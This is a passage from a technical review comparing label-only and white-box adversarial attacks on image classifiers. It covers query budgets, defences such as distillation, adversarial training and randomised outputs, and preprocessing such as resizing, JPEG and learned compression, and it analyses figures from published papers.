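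ImageNet distances shouldn't be compared across the papers. Carlini-Wagner's figure for a ResNet-50 is 0.18 in the Boundary Attack paper but 1.94 in the Opt paper and 1.51 in the Sign-OPT paper. Different pixel scales may be one reason. Cheng and colleagues give a distance of 209.63 for Boundary Attack after 4,000 queries. On a scale from 0 to 1, this would be a root-mean-square change of 0.54 per value. Uniform random noise differs that much from a photograph only if nearly every pixel in the photograph is close to black or white.

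One possible explanation is that the distances were measured after the usual normalisation for such networks, which divides pixel values by about 0.225 and so makes every distance about 4.4 times larger. If all the attacks were measured this way, the ratios between them would not change.

### HopSkipJump at limited budgets

The comparisons above mostly use large budgets. Chen and colleagues stopped at 25,000 queries, so their measurements are the better guide to what a label-only attacker can do with a limited number. They used 1,000 images for each of the smaller datasets and 100 for ImageNet, and reported median distances. The l2 and l-infinity columns come from separate runs, each of which minimised the distance shown:

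| Dataset and network | Goal | l2, 1,000 queries | l2, 5,000 | l2, 20,000 | l-infinity, 1,000 queries | l-infinity, 5,000 | l-infinity, 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small network | Untargeted | 2.46 | 1.67 | 1.48 | 0.235 | 0.167 | 0.136 |
| MNIST, small network | Targeted | 3.26 | 2.24 | 1.96 | 0.298 | 0.211 | 0.175 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | Untargeted | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.023 | 0.008 | 0.005 |
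| CIFAR-10, ResNet | Targeted | 2.53 | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.134 | 0.028 | 0.010 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | Untargeted | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.009 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | Targeted | 6.12 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.242 | 0.124 | 0.019 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Untargeted | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 | 0.057 | 0.017 | 0.007 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Targeted | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 | 0.329 | 0.219 | 0.091 |

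Boundary Attack's perturbations were much larger at each of these budgets on ImageNet. Its median untargeted perturbation was 36.86 after 1,000 queries, 31.95 after 5,000 and 2.71 after 20,000. Opt's median was 5.26 after 20,000 queries.

Chen and colleagues quote white-box figures only for targeted attacks. On CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner reaches an average l2 distance of 0.33, and BIM reaches an average l-infinity distance of 0.014. The ImageNet figures are 0.96 and 0.01, but they don't say whether these are medians or averages. They also don't name the networks behind these numbers or list white-box attacks among the baselines for their own tests. They may have taken the numbers from earlier papers, in which case the networks and images probably differ from their own.

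Dividing the targeted HopSkipJump medians by these figures gives:

| Targeted comparison | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l2 | 7.7 | 1.2 | 0.64 |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity | 9.6 | 2.0 | 0.71 |
| ImageNet, l2 | 75 | 40 | 11 |
| ImageNet, l-infinity | 33 | 22 | 9 |

The l-infinity row for ImageNet is very approximate because 0.01 has only one significant digit. The true value could be anywhere from 0.005 to 0.015, so the last ratio could be from 6 to 18.

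On CIFAR-10, the ratios below 1 either have the same explanation as before or reflect a different network. The Opt paper's average for targeted Carlini-Wagner is 0.19, and HopSkipJump's 0.21 is about 10% larger. On images of this size, 20,000 queries seem to be enough to bring the perturbation close to that of a white-box attack.

Chen and colleagues write that untargeted HopSkipJump performs comparably to the white-box attacks on ImageNet after 10,000 to 15,000 queries, but the white-box attacks in this comparison are targeted. The untargeted task is easier, so HopSkipJump's noise of 0.84 could be below the white-box 0.96 even if its search had stopped far from the minimum. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that targeted HopSkipJump can't match the white-box attacks within 25,000 queries. After 20,000 queries, its noise is about 11 times as large as that of the targeted white-box attacks.

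The Boundary Attack paper reports median distances for untargeted white-box attacks on an ImageNet ResNet-50: 0.106 for DeepFool and 0.182 for Carlini-Wagner. HopSkipJump's 0.84 is about 8 times the DeepFool distance and 5 times the Carlini-Wagner distance. These ratios would be about 22 and 13 after 5,000 queries, and about 92 and 54 after 1,000 queries.

These ratios are probably somewhat too high. Brendel and colleagues drew their images at random from the validation set and don't say whether they excluded the ones the network already misclassified. If they kept those images, about a quarter of the white-box distances would be zero, which would lower the median. Even so, the white-box distance would have to be several times larger to be comparable to HopSkipJump's at 20,000 queries.

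### Why the gap is small on some tasks and large on others

Input size has the strongest effect. On a larger image, a label-only attacker needs far more queries to estimate the gradient as accurately, and the search has to cover a greater distance. Boundary Attack makes little progress in its first 1,000 queries, so its distance at that point roughly indicates where the search begins. In the untargeted tests by Chen and colleagues, that distance was 6.14 on MNIST, 2.78 on CIFAR-10 and 36.86 on ImageNet, or about 5, 21 and 350 times the best white-box medians in the Boundary Attack paper.

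Even an attack that barely works therefore cannot look very bad on MNIST. HopSkipJump's median perturbation fell by a factor of only 1.7 on MNIST between 1,000 and 20,000 queries, compared with 12 on ImageNet. A ratio of 1.3 is thus much less impressive on MNIST than on ImageNet.

Targeted and untargeted attacks differ in both the smallest perturbation that works and the time needed to approach it. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have images of the same size, but CIFAR-100 has ten times as many labels. With 20,000 queries, HopSkipJump's targeted distance was 1.6 times its untargeted distance on CIFAR-10 (0.21 against 0.13) and about 5 times on CIFAR-100 (0.29 against 0.06). The untargeted distance was smaller on CIFAR-100 because having more labels makes it more likely that some wrong label is close by. The targeted distance was larger there, as extra labels don't make a randomly chosen one more likely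 to be close.

On ImageNet, HopSkipJump's targeted distance was 13 times its untargeted distance. Some of this gap would remain with unlimited queries. Brendel and colleagues ran Boundary Attack to convergence for both goals on VGG-19, and the targeted distance was still 5.8 times the untargeted one. For the white-box attacks, the smallest targeted distance was 5.5 times the smallest untargeted one. If ResNet-50 behaves similarly, the remaining factor of a little more than 2 in HopSkipJump's result comes from stopping the targeted search before it converged.

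Once the search has finished, the gap between label-only and white-box attacks is not necessarily wider for targeted attacks than for untargeted ones. In the Opt paper's CIFAR-10 test, Boundary Attack's ratio was 1.12 for targeted attacks and 1.48 for untargeted ones. The large targeted gap on ImageNet is mainly due to the query budget.

The starting point matters too, because the attack has a limited number of queries to move from the first image towards the original. Liu and colleagues measured the distance from the original image to the decision boundary along several starting directions on an ImageNet ResNet-50. The median l2 distance was 46.7 for Gaussian noise, 48.6 for uniform noise, 54.2 for an image from another class, and 26.1 for their own starting direction, which follows the original image's spatial frequencies.

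Those distances are for untargeted attacks, which can stop at any wrong label. A targeted attack on the same picture has to stay within the target label, so it usually starts further from it. This helps to explain why HopSkipJump's median distance on ImageNet after 1,000 queries was 71.99 for targeted attacks and 9.75 for untargeted ones.

The ratio at one query budget is a poor guide to the ratio at another. In the Sign-OPT paper, Cheng and colleagues tested Guessing Smart, a version of Boundary Attack that favours low-frequency noise, without the part that uses a substitute model. After 4,000 queries on ImageNet, Guessing Smart's distance was 16.69 and Sign-OPT's was 23.19. After 160,000 queries, the distances were 12.88 and 1.21. Relative to the paper's Carlini-Wagner result, Guessing Smart went from 11 times the noise to 8.5 times, and Sign-OPT from 15 times to 0.8.

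### What later attacks change

The newer label-only attacks should narrow the gap at limited budgets, but we can't always calculate by how much from their published tables. Xu and colleagues, for example, compared only attacks that don't read the target's gradients. Without a white-box distance for the same networks and images, their results show progress among label-only attacks but not how far the noise still exceeds the minimum.

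In the Inception-v4 results given earlier, HopSkipJump's noise after 20,000 queries was 2.6 times as large as ARS-OPT-S's. On Swin Transformer, a network with a very different design, the averages were 12.75 for HopSkipJump and 3.79 for ARS-OPT-S, a factor of 3.4. A similar improvement on the ResNet-50 that Chen and colleagues attacked would lower the ratio for targeted attacks from about 11 to between 3 and 4. This rough estimate assumes that the improvement carries over to another network and from averages to medians, and it uses the same uncertain white-box figure of 0.96. A proper measurement would run label-only attacks and a well-tuned minimum-norm white-box attack on the same network and images.

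Success rates in these newer papers don't fill the gap, because the noise limits are high. Xu and colleagues count an attack as successful when the mean squared error is below 0.001, a root-mean-square change of about 8 levels. That limit equals an l2 distance of 12.3 for a 224 by 224 pixel image, more than 100 times DeepFool's median on the ResNet-50 in the Boundary Attack paper. On CLIP, untargeted ARS-OPT got below the limit on 30.7% of images after 10,000 queries, and Sign-OPT on 19.4%.

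## Defended classifiers, where the comparison can reverse

Some defences move the decision boundary further from the image, so every attacker needs more noise. Others leave the boundary roughly where it was and make the gradients useless, which researchers call gradient masking. Masking can stop a white-box attack while hardly affecting a label-only one, so the label-only attacker sometimes appears to do better despite having less information.

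### A zero gradient beside a close boundary

The linear classifier from earlier has w = (3, 4) and f(x) = 1, so its boundary is 0.2 away from x. If it converts f into a probability for its label, p = 1/(1 + e^(−f)), then p is 0.73 and the gradient of the training loss, −log p, has a length of 1.34. FGSM and PGD work normally in this case.

Multiplying w and b by 100 raises f to 100, and p falls short of 1 by about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, p rounds to exactly 1 and the gradient to zero, so FGSM changes nothing. A score-based attacker who compares p at neighbouring inputs also sees no difference. But f has the same sign as before at every input, so the boundary is still 0.2 away. The classifier therefore returns the same labels as before, and a label-only attack finds the same perturbation.

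A white-box attacker who notices the problem can use the gradient of f, which again points along w, instead of the gradient of the loss, or can run the label-only attack. So when a label-only attack beats a white-box attack on a defended model, this shows only that the particular gradient attack failed.

### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation causes the same saturation in a neural network. The defender trains a network whose raw scores are divided by a temperature T before being converted to probabilities, then trains a second network of the same design to reproduce those probabilities. After training, the defender sets T back to 1, so the scores entering the conversion are T times as large as in training. With two labels and T = 100, a probability of 73% in training becomes the saturated p of the example above.

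The defence looked strong at first. Brendel and colleagues recount that the success rate of gradient attacks fell from close to 100% to 0.5%, then recovered to almost 100% when Carlini and Wagner applied the attacks to the raw scores. Brendel and colleagues ran Boundary Attack on two distilled networks, giving it only the labels. Converted to median l2 distances, their results were:

| Dataset | FGSM, standard network | FGSM, distilled network | Boundary Attack, standard network | Boundary Attack, distilled network |
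|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5.74 | Fails | 1.68 | 1.81 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.277 | Fails | 0.131 | 0.200 |

They call the perturbation sizes for standard and distilled networks "fairly similar". That is accurate for MNIST, where the size rose by 8%, but on CIFAR-10 it rose by 52%. Distillation trains a new network, whose boundary may be in a different place, and this may explain some of the increase. Even so, the distilled CIFAR-10 figure of 0.200 is a root-mean-square change of less than one level out of 255. The table shows a complete reversal, but only against FGSM, the weakest of the gradient attacks in their paper. An attack on the raw scores would probably have removed the reversal, but they didn't include one.

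### HopSkipJump on defended MNIST classifiers

Chen and colleagues tested HopSkipJump on three defences, all on MNIST, and chose stronger white-box attacks for comparison. The table gives the share of images on which each attack succeeded within a noise limit:

| Defence | HopSkipJump, l-infinity limit 0.3 | HopSkipJump, l2 limit 3.0 | White-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 86% (1,000 queries), 99% (50,000) | 91% (2,000 queries) | Carlini-Wagner: comparable to HopSkipJump with 10,000 to 50,000 queries |
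| Region-based classification | 82% (2,000 queries) | 93% (2,000 queries) | BPDA: comparable to HopSkipJump with 10,000 to 50,000 queries |
| Adversarial training | 11.0% (50,000 queries) | – | BIM: 7.4% at the l-infinity limit |

On the distilled network, masking had little effect on the number of queries HopSkipJump needed, as expected for an attack that uses only labels.

Region-based classification draws random points from a small cube around the input, asks a base network to label each one, and returns the majority label. The vote changes in steps, so it has no useful gradient. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), the white-box attack designed for such defences, uses the base network's gradient at a randomly shifted input. With enough queries, the label-only attack HopSkipJump did about as well as BPDA. With only 1,000 or 2,000 queries, it did worse than the best white-box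 attacks on these defences.

The noise limits are generous. HopSkipJump's median perturbation on the undefended MNIST network was already 2.46 after 1,000 queries, so a success rate above 90% at a limit of 3.0 shows only that the defence didn't move the decision boundary far.

For the random forest mentioned earlier, which sees each MNIST pixel as pure black or white, Chen and colleagues tried two thresholds for turning a pixel white:

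- With a threshold of 0.1, the model was 96% accurate on clean digits. About 96% of HopSkipJump's adversarial examples were within an l2 distance of 3 after 1,000 queries.
- With a threshold of 0.5, clean accuracy was 94.5%. HopSkipJump needed 3,000 queries to reach a median of 3, and 25,000 to get 99% of images within that distance. Boundary Attack's median was still 5 after 25,000 queries.

The difference comes from how far pixels must move to cross each threshold. At the lower threshold, raising all 784 pixels by just over 0.1, an l2 distance of about 2.8, would make the whole image white by the time it reaches the forest. At the higher threshold, a distance of 3 can turn only about 36 black pixels white. Chen and colleagues ran no white-box attack here. Gradient methods would have failed, but an attacker who can read the trees and the threshold could search directly for the pixels that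 need the least change to switch.

### Label-only attacks as a check on robustness claims

Papers on defences usually report robust accuracy, the share of images that a model still labels correctly under an attack that can add noise up to some limit. A weak attack makes this number too high. If the model's gradients are masked, PGD may be a weak attack even with many steps, and its output alone doesn't show whether the model is robust or only has masked gradients.

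A label-only attack can partly test whether a white-box attack overstates a defended model's robustness. *RayS* (2020), which introduced the sign-flipping attack described earlier, reports that the attack reduced robust accuracy below the PGD figure on several defended models, by as much as 28%. The paper calls such models "falsely robust". A gap in this direction means that PGD missed adversarial examples, even though it has more information than RayS.

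The test can reveal a problem with the gradients but can't rule one out. If RayS does no better than PGD, the gradients may be reliable, or both attacks may have stopped before finding the smallest adversarial perturbation. The second explanation becomes more likely as the query budget shrinks.

### When the boundary really is further away

Adversarial training moves the boundary by running an attack such as PGD on the training images and teaching the network to label the perturbed versions correctly. In the linear example, multiplying both f and w by 100 left the boundary 0.2 away. But if f(x) stays at 1 and the weights are (0.6, 0.8) instead of (3, 4), the boundary is at a distance of 1, five times as far. The gradient of this network is smaller but points in a useful direction.

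No attack can return less noise than the distance to the boundary, so a defense that moves the boundary farther away raises the noise needed by both white-box and label-only attacks. If the boundary is flat, HopSkipJump's noise after a given number of queries is a fixed multiple of the minimum. A minimum five times as large then makes the noise of both attacks five times as large, so the ratio between them needn't change. The ratio could shrink, because the label-only attack starts from an image as noisy as it would be without the defense, and that starting noise is now a smaller multiple of the minimum.

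On MNIST, HopSkipJump needed much larger perturbations against an adversarially trained network than against an undefended one. Its median l-infinity distance on the undefended network was 0.136 after 20,000 queries, while its distance on the adversarially trained network still exceeded 0.3 for 89% of images after 50,000 queries.

HopSkipJump did about as well as the best white-box attacks, so this is not another reversal. It left the model with an accuracy of 87.58%, which Chen and colleagues describe as close to the best white-box result. HopSkipJump's success rate of 11.0% is higher than BIM's 7.4%, which implies an accuracy of about 91%, but other white-box attacks were stronger than BIM.

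### Current robust models on ImageNet

Results are very different for large photographs and modern defences. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) tested attacks on nine defended ImageNet models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. They used 5,000 images and an l-infinity limit of 4/255, or four levels. Most of the attacks rely on substitute models. Square uses the target's scores, and SignFlip, which randomly flips signs in the perturbation, is the only label-only attack. Square and SignFlip each had 1,000 queries per image.

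Success rates on the seven models defended by adversarial training alone, with or without additional data augmentation and pretraining, were:

| Model | AutoAttack (white-box) | Square (scores) | SignFlip (labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.53% | 20.58% | 4.60% |
| ResNet-50 | 43.84% | 16.05% | 4.29% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 42.87% | 15.09% | 3.79% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 28.01% | 8.90% | 1.63% |
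| Swin-B | 27.14% | 8.71% | 1.28% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 25.95% | 8.56% | 1.42% |
| Swin-L | 25.98% | 8.65% | 1.65% |

The three ResNets had standard adversarial training, and the other four models had the additional measures. AutoAttack succeeded on 10 to 21 times as many images as SignFlip, and no model showed any sign of a reversal. Djilani and colleagues conclude that simple adversarial training is enough to stop most current attacks that lack access to the model's internals, and that defences built to resist AutoAttack also resist these attacks.

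For label-only attacks, this conclusion depends heavily on the query budget. HopSkipJump's median l-infinity distance on an undefended ImageNet ResNet-50 was 0.057 after 1,000 queries, more than three times the limit of 0.016 used here, and fell to 0.007 after 20,000. SignFlip didn't get above 40% even on the undefended ResNet-50, so its low scores on defended models reflect both a more distant boundary and a search that stopped very early. When Djilani and colleagues raised the noise limit to 16/255, SignFlip exceeded 20% on models with standard adversarial training.

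A fixed noise limit also exaggerates differences between attacks. If a label-only attack stops at four times the minimum noise, then under a limit of four levels it succeeds only on images whose boundary is within one level, and a good defence leaves few of those. From ResNet-18 to ConvNeXt-L, AutoAttack's success rate fell by a factor of 1.9 and SignFlip's by a factor of 3.2. Neither figure measures how much noise the attacks would have needed.

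Attacks that use substitutes reveal a weakness that AutoAttack's ranking does not show. The model in second place on the leaderboard combines a robust network with an undefended one. When the substitutes were undefended, it was often easier to attack than models with plain adversarial training, probably because the substitutes resembled its undefended half. BASES adjusts a group of substitutes using the target's answers. Replacing undefended substitutes with robust ones raised its success rate from 1.26% to 12.55% against the defended Swin-L, but lowered it from 81.08% to 17.94% against the undefended ResNet-50. Djilani and colleagues found that the gradients of robust models align better with those of other robust models, even across very different designs.

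### Randomised outputs

Some defences add randomness each time the model runs, so the same image can get different labels. Brendel and colleagues expected label-only attacks to work better than other attacks against such defences. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found instead that a little noise in the labels is usually enough to break label-only attacks.

The damage comes mainly from HopSkipJump's binary search, which on MNIST contains an error 54% of the time if 5% of labels are false. An attacker can reduce these errors by submitting every image several times and taking the majority label. Three submissions per image lower the share of faulty searches to about 10%, and five lower it to 1.7% but require five times as many queries.

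False labels do little harm to the gradient estimate, so an attack can save queries by repeating only those in the search and step tests. On ImageNet, repeating these five times and enlarging the gradient batches by the 23% given earlier would add about 45% to a 20,000-query attack, compared with 400% for repeating every query five times.

These figures are based on an error rate that is the same everywhere. If a defence randomises the input, the labels become less certain near the boundary, where the binary search converges. If the model returns the correct answer to the attacker's test only 55% of the time at a given point, the attacker needs about 270 repeats for a 95% chance that the majority is right. At 51%, it takes about 6,800.

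Chen and colleagues found that HopSkipJump became unstable against region-based classification. They therefore stopped its binary search once the remaining interval was 1% of the line between the original and adversarial images, a tolerance about 220 times coarser than their usual l2 setting for MNIST. This kept the attack out of the zone where the classifier's output was most uncertain, but HopSkipJump still converged slightly more slowly than on ordinary models.

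PopSkipJump, the attack by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, estimates how the label probabilities change around the boundary and uses this estimate to choose its queries. It is designed to match HopSkipJump's accuracy at every iteration and takes far fewer queries than majority voting. The researchers tested it on randomised defences from major conferences and found that randomness added almost no robustness to the underlying model. At high noise levels, however, PopSkipJump can need orders of magnitude more queries than HopSkipJump needs on a model with fixed outputs. Randomness of this kind increases the number of queries needed to find a small perturbation without making the smallest one much larger, so it protects mainly against attackers who can make only a limited number of queries.

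Chen and colleagues suggest two other defences aimed at the labels, but they didn't test either. A service could limit queries near the boundary or answer "unknown" when the model's confidence is low. The second defence would put a band of "unknown" answers between the original label and the one a targeted attacker wants, and the attacker would have to add enough noise to cross it.

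## Classifiers behind resizing, compression and denoising

The attacks described so far submitted images directly to a classifier. In a deployed system, a preprocessor usually changes the image first, for example by resizing or compressing it. If t is the preprocessor and f the classifier, the attacker sees only the label of f(t(x)). Many different inputs often produce the same t(x) and therefore get the same label. In *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2023) call this property invariance and argue that label-only attacks waste many queries on such inputs.

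Invariance hurts the attacker in two ways. The attacker learns nothing from a query if the preprocessor removes the change before the image reaches the classifier. Noise can also remain in parts of the image that don't affect t(x), where it adds to the perturbation size without helping to change the label. Changes to the first value in the earlier two-value example were wasted in the same way.

### Resizing and cropping

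Sitawarin and colleagues attacked a ResNet-18 that takes ImageNet photographs of 224 by 224 pixels. They put different preprocessors in front of it and ran Boundary Attack, Sign-OPT, HopSkipJump and QEBA on 1,000 random test images, with 5,000 queries per image. The attacks' default settings often worked badly on these pipelines, so they tried about five settings for each attack and reported the best, without counting the tuning queries toward the 5,000.

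The table shows mean l2 distances for untargeted HopSkipJump. The unaware attack treats the whole pipeline as a classifier, while the aware attack, explained below, uses knowledge of the preprocessor. The third column converts the unaware distance to a root-mean-square change over all pixels of the submitted image.

| Preprocessor | Unaware attack, l2 | Unaware attack, levels of 255 | Aware attack, l2 |
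|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | 2.4 | – |
| Crop, 256 to 224 pixels | 4.2 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| Nearest-neighbour resizing, 512 to 224 | 8.1 | 2.3 | 3.6 |
| Nearest-neighbour resizing, 1024 to 224 | 16.5 | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| Bicubic resizing, 1024 to 224 | 20.6 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Bilinear resizing, 1024 to 224 | 25.5 | 3.7 | 6.0 |

According to the paper's abstract, a single preprocessor can make these attacks up to seven times less effective. Bilinear resizing does increase the distance sevenfold, but mostly because the image is larger, not because the noise is stronger.

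Nearest-neighbour resizing shows this most clearly. To shrink an image from 1024 to 224 pixels a side, it keeps about one pixel in 21. HopSkipJump's random directions cover all the pixels evenly, but the labels depend only on the ones that the preprocessor keeps. On those pixels, the attack proceeds much as it would on a 224-pixel image and should end with about the same noise. The other pixels end up with noise of similar strength, because the labels contain no information that would help the attack remove it.

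If the noise per pixel stays the same while the number of pixels grows by a factor of 20.9, the l2 distance grows by a factor of √20.9, which is 1024/224 or 4.57. That turns 3.6 into 16.5, which matches the measured distance. The same calculation gives 4.1 for cropping and 8.2 for nearest-neighbour resizing from 512 pixels, and the measured distances were 4.2 and 8.1. In the 1024-pixel case, about 95% of the squared noise is on pixels that the preprocessor discards. The average change per pixel is 2.4 levels with or without the resizing, so the noise wouldn't look stronger in the full-size picture than in the small one.

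Sitawarin and colleagues ran no white-box attacks on these pipelines, but the effect on the comparison can be worked out for nearest-neighbour resizing. A white-box attacker who computes gradients through the whole pipeline gets a gradient of zero at every ignored pixel, so leaves it unchanged. The smallest perturbation then has the same l2 distance as without resizing. The ratio of label-only to white-box distance would rise by a factor of about 4.6, even though the label-only attack adds no more noise per pixel.

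### Taking the resizing into account

An attacker who knows about the resizing can avoid this waste by running an ordinary label-only attack on the small image that the classifier receives, then computing the smallest change to the original image that produces the attacked small image. Resizing is linear, so if M is its matrix and the attack changes the small image by r, the smallest matching change to the original is M⁺r, where M⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of M. For nearest-neighbour resizing, this adds r to the pixels that the preprocessor keeps.

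The distance falls from 16.5 to 3.7 for nearest-neighbour resizing but only from 25.5 to 6.0 for bilinear resizing. Bilinear resizing computes each output pixel as a weighted average of four input pixels, which weakens any noise in them. If the four weights are equal, raising the output by one level requires raising all four inputs by one level, an l2 change of 2 levels. If nearly all the weight is on one input, a change of about 1 level is enough. Averaged over the weights that occur when shrinking from 1024 to 224 pixels, the required change is about 1.57 levels. Multiplying by this factor would increase a distance of 3.6 to 5.7, close to the 6.0 that Sitawarin and colleagues measured.

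This part of the increase is a real disadvantage for the attacker. With bilinear resizing, the unaware attack's noise also rises from 2.4 to 3.7 levels per pixel, so the picture looks slightly noisier.

QEBA avoids the averaging problem because its coarse noise changes neighbouring pixels together, so averaging preserves the change. In unaware targeted attacks on 1024-pixel images, its mean distance was 90.5 with nearest-neighbour resizing, 90.3 with bilinear and 91.2 with bicubic, all about 13 levels per pixel. The aware version of QEBA reached 19.4 with nearest-neighbour resizing, which is also about 13 levels per pixel over the pixels that the preprocessor keeps.

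An aware attacker has to know which preprocessor the system uses. Sitawarin and colleagues showed that an attacker can often identify common preprocessors from labels alone, usually with fewer queries than it takes to find one adversarial example. The distances for aware attacks apply to an attacker who already knows the preprocessor, and they exclude the queries needed to identify it.

Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2022) had earlier adapted a label-only attack to the resizing step in *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*. They changed how the attack draws its random samples so that it exploits the resizing and the classifier together, and found that most existing defences against image-scaling attacks didn't stop it. An image-scaling attack hides a different picture in the pixels that resizing keeps, so the classifier may label the small image correctly while a person sees something else in the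 large one. The distances in this section are for attacks that change the classifier's decision with small noise, not for hidden pictures.

SNS, the sampling method by Gao and colleagues, already accounts for much of the gain on untargeted attacks. It reduced HopSkipJump's distance to 3.9 with nearest-neighbour resizing and 5.7 with bilinear resizing. It helped much less in targeted attacks. With nearest-neighbour resizing from 1024 pixels, HopSkipJump reached a distance of 112.6 with SNS, compared with 33.3 when it attacked the small image directly.

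### Rounding and JPEG

Quantisation rounds each pixel value to one of a fixed number of steps. Storing a picture in an ordinary 8-bit file does this too. JPEG compression converts blocks of the image into spatial frequencies and rounds those, more coarsely at lower quality settings. Neither operation changes the number of pixels, so an increase in l2 distance here does mean stronger noise:

| Preprocessor | Unaware attack, l2 | Unaware attack, levels | With SNS, l2 | Aware attack, l2 | Aware attack, levels |
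|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | 2.4 | – | – | – |
| 8-bit quantisation | 5.0 | 3.3 | 4.6 | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| 6-bit quantisation | 7.5 | 4.9 | 5.9 | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| 4-bit quantisation | 9.7 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| JPEG, quality 100 | 3.5 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| JPEG, quality 80 | 8.9 | 5.8 | 7.3 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 9.2 | 6.0 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

These are again mean distances for untargeted HopSkipJump, each with its best setting. The default setting did far worse, with a mean distance of 29.1 for 8-bit quantisation. HopSkipJump normally estimates gradients from sampled changes much smaller than one quantisation level. Rounding erases almost all of these changes, so the attacker gets the same label for nearly every sample.

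The remedy is to sample larger changes. Sitawarin and colleagues varied a setting they call a step size, but in Foolbox, the software they used, it controls the size of the sampled changes. Raising it from 10 to 100,000 lowered the distance for 4-bit quantisation from 32.3 to 9.7. At that setting and distance, a sample changes each pixel value by about four levels on average. The rounding steps are 17 levels apart, so roughly one value in five rounds differently, which changes the classifier's input.

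The aware attack for rounding and JPEG can't skip the preprocessor, so it favours random directions that strongly affect the preprocessor's output. Once it gets a wrong label, it searches for the smallest change to the original image that keeps the label wrong after preprocessing. At JPEG quality 60, this attack lowered the distance from 9.2 to 1.5, a larger reduction than for either kind of resizing.

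A distance of 1.5 is less than half of the 3.6 that HopSkipJump needed on the bare classifier, so JPEG seems to have made this classifier easier to fool, even though the unaware results suggest a strong defence. One possible reason is that rounding can amplify noise as well as remove it. A tiny change to a frequency close to a rounding threshold makes it jump a whole step, much like the pixels near the threshold in the random forest on black-and-white digits. Compression may also push some images closer to the decision boundary, or across it, before the attacker adds any noise. The paper doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

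### Learned compression and denoising

A learned compressor replaces JPEG's fixed frequency conversion with a neural network trained on images. According to *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* (2025), such compressors can produce realistic pictures even from very small files. Sitawarin and colleagues tested several of them, as well as SwinIR, a neural network that removes noise from images. The distances are means for untargeted HopSkipJump, and a lower level means stronger compression:

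| Learned preprocessor | Unaware attack | With SNS | Aware attack | Unaware ÷ aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior, level 8 | 25.1 | 17.6 | 15.8 | 1.6 |
| Hyperprior, level 6 | 28.7 | 17.0 | 14.0 | 2.1 |
| Factorized, level 8 | 24.0 | 15.1 | 13.9 | 1.7 |
| Factorized, level 6 | 26.9 | 10.4 | 11.7 | 2.3 |
| Attention, level 6 | 25.7 or 33.8 | 12.6 or 14.3 | 14.3 or 12.6 | 1.8 or 2.7 |
| Attention, level 4 | 31.3 | 13.7 | 13.4 | 2.3 |
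| Anchor, level 6 | 27.3 | 8.7 | 7.0 | 3.9 |
| Anchor, level 4 | 32.7 | 7.8 | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| SwinIR denoiser | 24.4 | 55.0 | 10.5 | 2.3 |

The paper gives two sets of figures for the attention-based compressor at level 6. One table has 33.8 for the unaware attack, 14.3 with SNS and 12.6 for the aware attack. Another has 25.7, 12.6 and 14.3, with the last two figures swapped. The other compressor in both tables has identical figures in each, so a different experimental setup is unlikely to be the reason, and one of the rows probably contains a copying error. Knowing about the compressor helps in both tables, but the aware attack beats SNS in only one.

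The compressors took images of 256 by 256 pixels, but Sitawarin and colleagues used 128 by 128 for SwinIR because of memory limits, so they advise against comparing distances across these preprocessors. SwinIR's 24.4 is among the lowest unaware distances in the table, but on such a small image it is a root-mean-square change of about 28 levels. The compressors' unaware distances correspond to between 14 and 19 levels. All of this noise is much stronger than any in the resizing and JPEG results for untargeted HopSkipJump. Without a test on the bare classifier at the same image sizes, it is unclear how much of the noise comes from the learned preprocessor.

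Taking the preprocessor into account helped less here than with JPEG at quality 60, where the distance fell by a factor of six. The gain was even smaller in targeted attacks. With the hyperprior compressor at level 8, HopSkipJump's distance fell from 92.0 to 75.2 and QEBA's only from 78.6 to 75.8.

There are three possible reasons. The aware attack assumes that preprocessing an image twice gives the same result as preprocessing it once, which is true of rounding but not of these networks. A learned compressor also doesn't ignore a simple set of pixels that an attacker could leave unchanged. And because computing gradients through a large network takes a lot of computation, Sitawarin and colleagues gave the final search for a smaller perturbation three rounds instead of ten. They didn't test how much each of these matters, so a better attack might find much smaller perturbations.

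A learned preprocessor can also amplify adversarial noise. In *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training* (2021), a learned defence increased the average l1 distance (the sum of the absolute differences) between adversarial and clean images from 7.51 to 18.68. An attacker who can find noise that the preprocessor amplifies benefits from it, but finding such noise from labels alone may take many queries.

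More recent work suggests that some learned compressors offer real protection. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports that compressors with realistic output are much harder to attack than those with less realistic output, which existing attacks can break. The paper attributes this to the realistic output's similarity to natural images, and its analysis rules out gradient masking. If that is right, a realistic compressor moves the pipeline's decision boundary further from the image, as adversarial training does. A better attack might still succeed, and the paper presents realism as a challenge for future attacks.

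### More queries and longer chains

Sitawarin and colleagues found that the unaware attack never matched the aware one when they ran targeted QEBA with budgets from 500 to 50,000 queries. The distances stopped falling after about 10,000 queries. With nearest-neighbour resizing from 1024 pixels, the unaware distance was 4.5 to 4.8 times the aware distance at every budget. With JPEG at quality 60, this ratio grew from 1.1 at 500 queries to 2.5 beyond 10,000.

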